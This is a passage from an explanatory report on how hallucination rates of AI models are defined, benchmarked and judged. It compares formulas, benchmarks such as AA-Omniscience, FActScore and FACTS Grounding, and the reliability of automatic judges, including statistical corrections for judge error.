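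Their classification makes sense for a developer who plans to connect a model to a search tool. The model then has to recognise when it needs to search, and the third formula measures something close to that. The second formula fits the handbook contract, which excludes abstentions. The first is the easiest to misuse, because a supplier can lower the resulting rate by making the assistant abstain more.

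The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest Omniscience Index in late 2025, despite a hallucination rate of 88%. The model also answered 54% of the questions correctly. The hallucination rate therefore can't be a share of all answers, because the two shares would add up to 142%. The newsletter article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* mistakenly treats it as one.

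The formulas can give very different results for the same model, as with the recent Claude Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions, answered 67.2% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 24% of all questions and 25% of those it attempted. A supplier could truthfully advertise 24%, 25% or 72.6%. The hallucination rate of its predecessor, Fable 5, was 63.6%, so the newer model appears to be nine percentage points worse. As a share of all questions, though, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24%, while right answers rose from 65.4% to 67.2%.

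### Scores in late 2026

The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate". But in Artificial Analysis' early November results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, while another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4%. Carbon had the highest net score, the new name for the Omniscience Index, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

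Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 does better on this benchmark depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The table combines published scores with figures that follow from them by arithmetic, so some entries are approximate:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect answers | 5% | 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
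| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. Carbon has the lower hallucination rate under all three formulas, so the choice is between fewer errors and more answers. The last row is a little unfair to both models, because they might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated the three-point penalty for a mistake.

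A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In the September 2026 results for the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B ranked first with a rate of 1%. It has about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by current standards. The rate means that it gave wrong answers to only about 1% of the questions it didn't get right. Such a small model must have failed to get many questions right, so it probably abstained on most of the test.

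According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models, by the same measure, fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. Any of the three formulas would show an improvement. Because Astra also answered more questions correctly, its number of wrong answers fell by a larger proportion than the rate did.

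Anyone comparing these scores over time needs to check which version of the test produced them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. It also changed the judge from a Google model to an OpenAI one, and it warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Even within the first version, scores on the updated benchmarks rose slightly after Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading in August.

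The company has also published some of the new questions, which raises the risk that developers will train on them. When version 1.1 came out in October, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This suggests the public questions were a fair sample of the whole set at that time. Only a later comparison could show whether models have since learned the answers.

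A leaderboard score listed under one model's name may also include answers from another model. When a safety filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model answers instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The score therefore reflects the mixture of models that a buyer using the same service will get, rather than Fable 5 alone.

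### Long answers divided into claims

A short answer can be graded as right or wrong, but a page of text can contain dozens of claims that need separate checks. In FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model writes biographies. A second model splits each biography into statements that each contain one fact, and a judge checks every statement against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model wrote, excluding abstentions. A model can raise its score by writing only a few safe statements about each person.

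Google DeepMind researchers tried to close that loophole in 2024 with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, a procedure for grading the answers. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. A language model then searches Google for evidence on each remaining fact and decides whether the results support it. If an answer has $S$ supported and $U$ unsupported facts, and a good answer should contain about $K$ supported facts, the score is

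$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P=\frac{S}{S+U}, \qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

An answer with no supported facts scores zero.

Under this metric, a longer answer can score higher despite containing more errors. Suppose one answer has 10 supported facts and no errors, and another has 60 supported facts and 15 unsupported ones. FActScore's method would give them 100% and 80%. With $K=64$, one of the values used in the paper, they score 0.27 and 0.86. Rewarding thoroughness is sensible for an encyclopedia article, but a buyer who wants few false claims would prefer the shorter answer.

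VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only the verifiable claims in a text, then checks them against search results. FActScore's method assumes that everything in a text can be checked, which is roughly true of biographies but not of advice or opinion. A method that counted every statement might mark "It's best to book early" as unsupported, whereas VeriScore would leave it out of the calculation. VeriScore also sets $K$ separately for each kind of text, using the median number of claims in the models' answers.

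SAFE and VeriScore label a claim "unsupported" when the search results don't confirm it, so a true but obscure claim can count as an error, and a false claim that many websites repeat can pass.

These scores use claims as the unit, while the handbook contract uses answers. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, the chance that all 20 are true is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

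Although 98% of claims are true, 33% of answers contain at least one false claim. For only 2% of answers to contain any false claims, the error rate per claim would have to be about 0.1%.

Errors in one answer are rarely independent, because a model that mistakes one person for another will get several facts wrong together. If 2% of claims are false and each answer contains 20 claims, the share of answers with at least one error could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. It would be 2% if every affected answer were entirely false, and 40% if no answer had more than one false claim. The buyer therefore can't convert a claim-level rate into an answer-level rate without seeing how the errors are distributed.

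A buyer also can't assume that a model which answers a short question correctly will get the same fact right in a longer answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tests this by asking a model five short questions one at a time, then combining all five into a single long query. A model judge grades both sets of answers against the same references, which gives a short-form accuracy, a long-form accuracy and a measure of how often the short and long answers agree. Because the facts are identical, a gap between the two accuracies can't come from harder subject matter. Comparing a SimpleQA score with a FActScore can't isolate the effect of length, because the questions, references and units all differ.

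### Answers checked against a supplied text

Benchmarks for groundedness are closer to the handbook assistant's job than any closed-book test.

The software company Vectara runs the best-known leaderboard of this kind. It asks each model to summarize a set of articles, using only the information in each article. HHEM, a classifier Vectara trained for this purpose, then classifies each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries classified as inconsistent. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, and Vectara reports separately how often each model produced a summary. Because HHEM classifies each summary as a whole, a summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as one with ten.

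Vectara's first dataset consisted mainly of short news articles, and by 2025 the best models had hallucination rates of about 1% on it. In November 2025 Vectara switched to about 7,700 articles, many of them much longer and on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had rates above 10% on the new set. These rates were higher because longer, more technical articles are harder to summarise accurately, and longer summaries have more places for an error. A contract that cites "the Vectara leaderboard" without a date could therefore refer to either the older, nearly solved test or the newer, more demanding one.

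FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, counts refusals and evasive answers as failures, whereas Vectara's rate leaves refusals out. Each of the 1,719 prompts in FACTS Grounding has a document of up to about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary. Three language models from different developers first judge whether the response adequately addresses the request, then whether the document supports everything in the response. A response must pass both checks, so "please consult the document" would fail. The score is the average across the three judges.

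Google DeepMind (2025) later included the test in a suite of four, alongside questions about images, questions answered from memory and questions that require searching. Gemini 3 Pro came first among 15 models in December 2025, with an overall score of 68.8%. Its error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search questions and 35% lower on the memory questions.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much a model's apparent reliability can depend on the benchmark. At the end of 2025, it led both the FACTS suite and the Omniscience Index, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%, and it was well behind several smaller models on Vectara's new dataset. These results are consistent because the model answered many questions correctly, rarely abstained when it couldn't, and sometimes added unsupported details to summaries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Vectara's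 leaderboard and AA-Omniscience together under factuality and truthfulness, although Vectara's leaderboard measures groundedness.

More recent results suggest a similar gap. Artificial Analysis also runs GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark of 100 professional tasks based on long documents. The main score is the share of attempts that meet every criterion for a task. GPT-6 Astra scored 31%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience had fallen by 41 percentage points. The two scores measure different things, and a response can fail GDP.pdf because it is incomplete. But a buyer who saw only the closed-book result might expect a much larger improvement on documents.

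GDP.pdf can also miss hallucinations. Its judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document, so it cannot detect an invented figure that no criterion covers. MLCR-AA, a medical benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, requires the whole answer to be complete and to contain no claim that contradicts the patient's record. That rule is still weaker than the handbook contract's, because it would allow the claim about free gym membership, which the handbook neither supports nor contradicts.

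### Agents and long conversations

An AI agent may read hundreds of files and work through many steps before it produces anything, which makes it harder to choose a denominator for its hallucination rate. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a 2026 benchmark of legal work, avoids the problem by making hallucination a reason to fail a task. The agent receives case documents and must produce something a lawyer might use, such as a memo or a deposition summary. The benchmark has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law.

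Three model judges grade the work against a list of criteria. The task's score is the fraction of judges who pass the work on every criterion, so it earns two-thirds of a point if two of them do. The benchmark also checks the work against the source documents, and one material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. The final score is the average over all tasks.

A law firm would probably see it the same way, since an invented clause in an otherwise excellent memo can do real damage. But readers can't convert the score back into a hallucination rate, because an agent that scores 40% might have invented something in many tasks or left out required points. A contract using this approach would also have to define "material", which is a matter of judgement.

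Other agent benchmarks can give credit for work that contains hallucinations. AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, gives agents business tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks. Its judges do not see the external sources an agent cites, so the instructions require them to assess whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, not whether the source confirms the claim. The judges can't fairly reject a citation they can't open, but a convincing invented one could satisfy the criterion.

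*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a healthcare agent remembers what a patient has told it over long conversations. It uses about 100 simulated conversations for each of 20 patients with chronic diseases, and medical professionals checked the results. After every ten conversations, the agent answers questions using only what it has heard so far. Some of the 1,939 questions concern details such as allergies, where a false memory could be dangerous.

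Each answer scores one if it is correct and zero if it isn't. With access to the full text of past conversations, the agent averaged 52% accuracy, which fell to 39% after Wang and colleagues added conversations about general health and the patient's relatives. Some of the failures may be hallucinations and others may be admissions that the agent doesn't remember, but both score zero. Using this benchmark to test hallucination would require grading wrong answers and abstentions separately, as SimpleQA does.

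### When the formula makes little difference

If two models get the same number of questions right, all three short-answer formulas rank them in the same order, because each rate then rises with the number of wrong answers. The formulas can rank two models in opposite orders when accuracy and abstention rates both differ, as they did for models A and B. If no model abstains, the first two formulas give the same rate. Unless the judge allows partial credit, the third then gives 100% to every model that makes a mistake, so it can't be used to rank those models.

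Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found a case where the choice of formula hardly mattered. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. The papers came from eight fields and ranged from rarely cited to famous. A program compared each list with the true one and counted matches ($M$), invented or wrong names ($H$), and true authors the model missed ($U$).

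Zhong and colleagues calculated the hallucination rate in three ways. The formulas can give very different rates for the same paper. In the table's first example, the paper has four authors, and the model gives two right names and two wrong ones. In the second, the paper has one author, and the model gives the right name and two wrong ones.

| Formula | Four authors | One author |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\dfrac{M}{\max(M+H,\;M+U)}$ | 50% | 67% |
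| $\dfrac{H+U}{M+H+U}$ | 67% | 67% |
| $\dfrac{2HU}{(M+H)U+(M+U)H}$ | 50% | 0% |

The third formula gives zero in the second example because it penalises wrong names only when the model has also missed someone. Yet across the real data, the correlation between any two of the formulas was at least 0.98. All three gave lower hallucination rates for papers that were cited more often. With the second formula, the rate was above 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

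The three formulas likely agree in part because many answers got every name wrong, which gives 100% under all of them. The prompt also required a list of names and didn't allow the model to abstain, so a wrong name usually took the place of a right one. In Zhong and colleagues' calculations, the share of listed names that were wrong and the share of true authors that were missing differed by only 0.7 percentage points on average.

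The choice of papers affected the hallucination rate much more than the formula did. Zhong and colleagues sampled up to 100 papers from each field at each citation level, so highly cited papers make up a far larger share of the test than of the literature. In their full collection of 1.92 million papers, 37% had at most two citations. An average over the test set therefore doesn't estimate the rate for a random paper or for the papers users are likely to ask about.

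The form of the question mattered just as much. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose from four author lists instead of writing one, its accuracy on the least cited papers rose from nearly zero to 79%, after a correction for lucky guesses. Its accuracy was lower when one of the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but still far above chance.

Zhong and colleagues warn that their rates may overstate how often a deployed assistant would invent authors, since it could look them up or decline to answer. They leave it to future work to measure how many errors would become abstentions if the prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer. If the three models used that option at very different rates, the choice of denominator could start to affect their ranking.

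## Whether hallucination metrics agree with people and with each other

Zhong and colleagues could compare each model's list of authors with the real one. Most text has no known correct answer to compare against, so a benchmark needs a metric to detect hallucinations, and the metric is sometimes wrong too. Researchers test a metric by asking people to label a set of outputs as hallucinated or sound, running the metric on the same outputs and comparing the results.

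The comparison gives a metric's sensitivity, which is the share of hallucinated outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of sound outputs it doesn't flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A metric that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random gets 50%. For metrics that produce a score instead of a verdict, researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a random hallucinated output is scored as more likely to be hallucinated than a random sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

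### The main types of metric

- Word overlap. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and in a reference text. BERTScore is a relative that compares the meanings of words instead of requiring exact matches.
- Entailment classifiers. A small trained model decides whether one text follows from another. "You have 20 days of leave" follows from the staff handbook, and "you get a free gym membership" does not.
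- Question-answering checks. A metric called Q² generates questions from the output, such as "How many days of leave do employees get?", finds the answers in the source text and compares them with what the output states.
- Model judges. These usually receive a source or a reference answer along with the output.
- Uncertainty measures. To compute semantic entropy, a tester has the model answer one question several times and groups the answers by meaning. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls into group $i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Ten answers of "20 days" give zero, and five of "20" with five of "25" give 0.69. This needs no source text.

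### One comparison of many metrics

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, used four datasets to test six types of metric: word overlap, similarity of meaning, trained evaluators from the UniEval suite, Q², classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict, and an ensemble of several of the others. The two classifiers were Critic, which is an entailment model trained on dialogue, and a language model used as a judge. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but according to its appendix it was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model.

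Two of the datasets came with responses and labels. Begin contains three collections of conversations in which people marked the unfaithful responses. HaluEval pairs correct responses with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT wrote. The table gives each metric's weighted F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for each label, weighted by how common the label is. The last column shows what a metric would score by flagging every response.

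| Dataset | Critic | Model judge | Q² | Ensemble | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Begin, Topical-Chat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

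The model judge had the best average, 0.74, and was the only metric that did reasonably well throughout. Critic fell from 0.83 on Wizard of Wikipedia to 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues. Both datasets consist of conversations based on supplied facts, so a buyer can't assume that a metric will work on a new dataset just because the task looks the same. Q², by contrast, did best on HaluEval's questions.

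The metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Kulkarni and colleagues ranked responses by each metric's score and found that most of the correlations between the rankings were weak. On Begin, the correlation between UniEval's consistency evaluator and the model judge was negative.

### Agreement that comes from skewed labels

People marked about 83% of the CMU-DoG responses as hallucinated. The consistency evaluator flagged 2,949 of the 2,950, so it agreed with people 83% of the time without distinguishing hallucinated responses from the rest. Its F1 was 0.75, nearly as high as Critic's. On Topical-Chat, flagging every response would beat the model judge. Kulkarni and colleagues compare the scores with a random baseline of 0.50 to 0.56, which is too easy to beat when most responses are marked as hallucinated.

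Skewed labels also make metrics appear to agree with each other. The consistency evaluator and a version of BERTScore were right about the same responses more than 80% of the time on these two collections, because both flagged almost everything. Two metrics that each flag 90% of responses at random would agree on 82% of them.

In a contract, the skew would be reversed. If the handbook assistant hallucinates in 2% of its answers, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 98% of the time. As with the melanoma app, a useless test can still score a high percentage, so the buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity separately.

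Kulkarni and colleagues generated responses to TruthfulQA and FaithDial with 37 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and checked whether metric scores improved with model size. Only the model judge showed a consistent effect of size. This test provides weaker evidence, because larger models may not always hallucinate less. The Gemma models often abstained, which lowered their BERTScore but improved their Critic and model-judge scores. A buyer who wants to exclude abstentions has to do so before applying any of these metrics.

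### Labels borrowed from another metric

Human labels are expensive, so researchers who develop hallucination detectors have often used ROUGE to label answers as right or wrong. They commonly count an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that labelling answers this way can make a detector look much better than it is.

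Three people labeled 200 answers, chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and a model judge disagreed. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 96% of the errors, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge flagged. These percentages would probably be higher on a random sample.

The researchers then re-scored published detectors using the judge's labels instead of ROUGE's. One detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. This detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on Mistral 7B's answers to real search questions. That is a drop of 31%; the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. The AUROC of semantic entropy, another detector, fell from 0.84 to 0.73 on the same answers, and its average over three datasets barely changed with Llama 3.1 8B.

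The cause seems to be length. ROUGE gives a low score to any answer of more than about 100 tokens, even a correct one, because most of the answer's words are missing from a short reference. A detector that responds to length will then seem to detect hallucinations. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no new claims, raised one AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96.

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length has some value in detecting them. When the judge supplied the labels and the models saw a few examples first, the average length of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy had 0.77 and 0.73, a small gain for a much more complicated method. The models are small and now old, and the judge counted refusals as hallucinations, so a buyer shouldn't rely on the exact figures. Any supplier can still easily compare a detector with answer length.

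### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five evaluators that decide whether a source document supports a claim. They used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 datasets with human labels, and split one dataset to get 14 in total. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a specialised 7-billion-parameter model, had similar average balanced accuracy (76% and 77%). But on 5 of the 14 datasets, they both flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

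On a dataset of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy but tended to make opposite errors. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck's figures were almost the reverse. A buyer who knew only the balanced accuracy couldn't tell whether an evaluator would report too many hallucinations or too few.

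Evaluators can also err in opposite directions on the same summaries. On one set, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12 percentage points, while a small evaluator with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11 points. The errors grew to 18 and 21 points for the share of hallucinated summaries, meaning those with at least one unsupported claim.

Godbole and Jia traced some of the mistakes to wording. In summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused most of the source's wording. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily.

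Some evaluators read a long document in pieces and accept a claim only if a single piece supports it, so they can reject a correct answer that combines a rule at the start of the handbook with an exception near the end.

### What a model judge needs to see

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replies that the retrieved passages don't contain enough information, although one of them gives a price range per square foot. A model judge given only the reply found no error in three attempts, but it flagged the reply when it was also given the passages.

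Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran a wider test of whether judges need the source documents, using 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact and three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents, little better than chance, and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but the choice of judge affected accuracy far less than access to the documents did. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks like GDP.pdf, whose judge doesn't receive the source document.

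A reference answer can replace the source for some tasks. On short questions with one correct answer, a judge with only the reference reached 92%, and a judge with the source text reached 85%. On news summaries, adding a human-written reference summary to the article reduced the judge's balanced accuracy from 77% to 62%. The judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%, probably because a good summary may include facts that the reference leaves out. These results support giving the judge a reference answer in tests like SimpleQA, but not in summarisation tests.

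With only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge still found 98% as many errors as with the full source, but it raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.4 to 2.9 per sound answer. Kumar and colleagues scored these two experiments with another language model, so these results are less certain than those on LLM-AggreFact, which they scored directly against human labels.

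Even when given the source, Opus 4.8 did only about as well on LLM-AggreFact as Bespoke-MiniCheck had in Godbole and Jia's study almost two years earlier. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. Judges may have improved little on this task, or ambiguous and mistaken labels may limit the score. Testing newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 wouldn't show which explanation is right unless someone also checked the labels.

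Examples of human judgements can also help detectors. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, found that no unaided detector averaged more than 78% balanced accuracy over four datasets. HHEM-2.1-Open, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard at the time, averaged 66% on whole summaries. Giving OpenAI's o3-mini nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on their hallucinations, raised its balanced accuracy on a set of difficult summaries from at most 69% to 84%. The model caught 81% of the clear hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound summaries.

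Most of the researchers worked for Vectara, but the finding reflects poorly on Vectara's own classifier. The method works only if people have already annotated several responses to the same source. The buyer of the handbook assistant could collect such annotations for the most common questions about leave or sick pay, but not for every question an employee might ask.

### How far people agree

A judge can't be expected to match human labels more closely than people match each other. Raw agreement is misleading when hallucinations are rare, so researchers use measures that correct for chance. If people agree on a share $p_o$ of outputs and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, Cohen's kappa is

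$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also handles larger groups and missing labels. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

The three annotators in *The Illusion of Progress* were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers, but they reached a kappa of 0.80 on short answers. Experts have reached lower agreement on harder material. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains summaries from ten models, mainly ones on which automatic detectors disagreed. Its 11 annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, sometimes agreed no better than chance when working independently. After discussing their differences, they reached an alpha of 0.75 for separating clear hallucinations from fully consistent summaries.

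Borderline cases were harder. Bao and colleagues used the label "benign" for unsupported statements that are true or sensible and "questionable" for cases where reasonable people may differ. When they grouped benign summaries with consistent ones and kept questionable ones separate, alpha fell to 0.58. The treatment of these cases also changes the rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had clear hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, but the figure rises to 84% if both borderline labels count, and its rank among the ten models drops from fourth to joint seventh. (The rates are this high because the summaries are hard cases.)

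The handbook assistant can pass or fail depending on how disagreements between people are counted. Suppose two personnel specialists check 1,000 answers and each flags 20, but only 12 answers are on both lists. They agree on 98.4% of the answers, and kappa is 0.59. The hallucination rate is 1.2% if both must flag an answer and 2.8% if one is enough. The contract requires two specialists, so it has to state how to count an answer that only one of them flags.

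### What judge errors do to a 2% limit

Suppose the assistant hallucinates in 2% of its answers, and the judge catches 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers. The judge's balanced accuracy is 87.5%, higher than any of the judges above achieved on groundedness. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 16 of the 20 hallucinations and 49 of the 980 sound answers. It therefore reports a hallucination rate of 6.5%, and about three-quarters of its flags are false alarms.

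An assistant that never hallucinated would still have a reported hallucination rate of 5%. If the contract required 149 answers with no flags, this assistant would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing.

This judge overstates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is above 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this kind of crossover point for any imperfect judge and recommend correcting the reported rate.

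### Correcting the reported rate

If $r$ is the true hallucination rate, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $f$ the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, the reported rate is $p = rs + (1-r)f$. Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, the formula gives $(0.065-0.05)/(0.80-0.05) = 0.02$, which is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is a classic formula for estimating prevalence from imperfect measurements. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is sometimes wrong.

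Nobody knows $s$ and $f$ exactly, so the tester has to estimate them by having people label some of the answers. If the judge grades $n$ answers, and people label $m_0$ sound answers and $m_1$ hallucinated ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-r)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{r^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected rate in the example is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 8%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to find out which kind of answer needs more labels, which in this example would be the sound answers.

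Even so, for such a strict limit, the correction takes more human labelling than grading without the judge. To estimate the rate to within one percentage point, the tester would need human labels for more than 3,000 sound answers, however many answers the judge graded. If specialists graded the assistant's answers themselves, about 750 answers would be enough. With a sensitivity of 80%, the judge saves labour only if its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. Lee and colleagues also find that correcting a judge's results beats human grading only for some combinations of true rate and judge quality.

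This judge is better used to choose which answers people check. It would flag about 325 of 5,000 answers, and specialists could review those and confirm about 80 hallucinations. Dividing the confirmed rate of 1.6% by the judge's sensitivity of 80% gives an estimated hallucination rate of 2%. If the tester measured the sensitivity on 100 known hallucinations, the estimate would be accurate to about half a percentage point. Those hallucinations must be typical of the assistant's own, though, because a judge may catch invented benefits more often than wrong numbers.

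### When the correction fails

The formula divides by $s-f$, so it becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell hallucinations from sound answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a case when Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct. For answers from Gemma 3 12B, $s-f$ was only 0.09 and its confidence interval included zero, so no correction could recover much from the verdicts.

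Correction can also fail because a judge makes different errors on different models' answers. For answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to the same biology questions, the difference was 0.38. Using the same error rates for both models requires fewer labels, but in Fiedler's study the corrected estimate then wrongly ranked the more accurate model below the other, with apparent confidence.

The same thing could happen when a supplier updates the handbook assistant. Suppose the new version paraphrases more, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%. If the true hallucination rate is still 2%, the judge reports 9.4%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 5.9%, so the hallucination rate appears to have tripled when it hasn't changed.

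Lee and colleagues defend the formula by arguing that it stays unbiased when the new answers contain a different share of errors. This holds as long as $s$ and $f$ stay the same, but Fiedler's results show that they may change. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge separately for each model. Another method, PPI++, starts with the error rate people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rates on the full test and on that sample. It needs labels for every model, but was more stable in Fiedler's simulations.

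A labelled sample may also contain too few hallucinations to measure an evaluator's errors reliably. Godbole and Jia measured the errors of one evaluator, Bespoke-MiniCheck, on one model's outputs and used them to correct the estimated hallucination rates for five other models. On one set of news summaries, the correction increased the average error in those rates from 4 to 15 percentage points. When they measured the evaluator's errors on the model that hallucinated least, the average error was 66 points. A supplier whose assistant rarely hallucinates has the same problem, because 1,000 answers might contain only 20 hallucinations.

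Moving the evaluator's cut-off until its rate matched the human rate on the labelled sample worked better, reducing the average error on all four sets to between 2 and 6 points. But this method requires a metric that gives a score, and even a 2-point error is as large as the contract's whole limit.

### Ranking systems with an imperfect metric

A metric can rank systems correctly even if its rates are wrong, when the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every system. The judge in the example would put two assistants with true rates of 2% and 4% in the right order, although the rates it reported, 6.5% and 8%, would be far too high.

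There is some evidence that automatic detectors can rank models much as people do even when they often misjudge individual summaries. The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of only 58% on their difficult summaries. But their human labels ranked the ten models much as Vectara's automatic leaderboard did. When all types of hallucination were counted, the two rankings disagreed on the order of only 6 of the 45 pairs of models. Tamber and colleagues repeated the comparison with a slightly larger set of summaries and found 16 reversed pairs, where random rankings would give about 22. The ranking from their own judge, which was given annotated examples, reversed 6.

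In Godbole and Jia's results, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that they did show. Encouragingly, none of the five evaluators rated a system significantly better than another when the human labels showed it was significantly worse.

A model judge's ranking is less trustworthy when the systems are very different. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the hallucination rate was off by 7 percentage points for small models but by less than 1 point for large ones. A buyer could reasonably use a model judge to cut ten candidate assistants to three, as long as near-ties stay on the list, and then pay specialists to grade the remaining assistants' answers.

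## Whether fairness metrics agree and predict behaviour in real tasks

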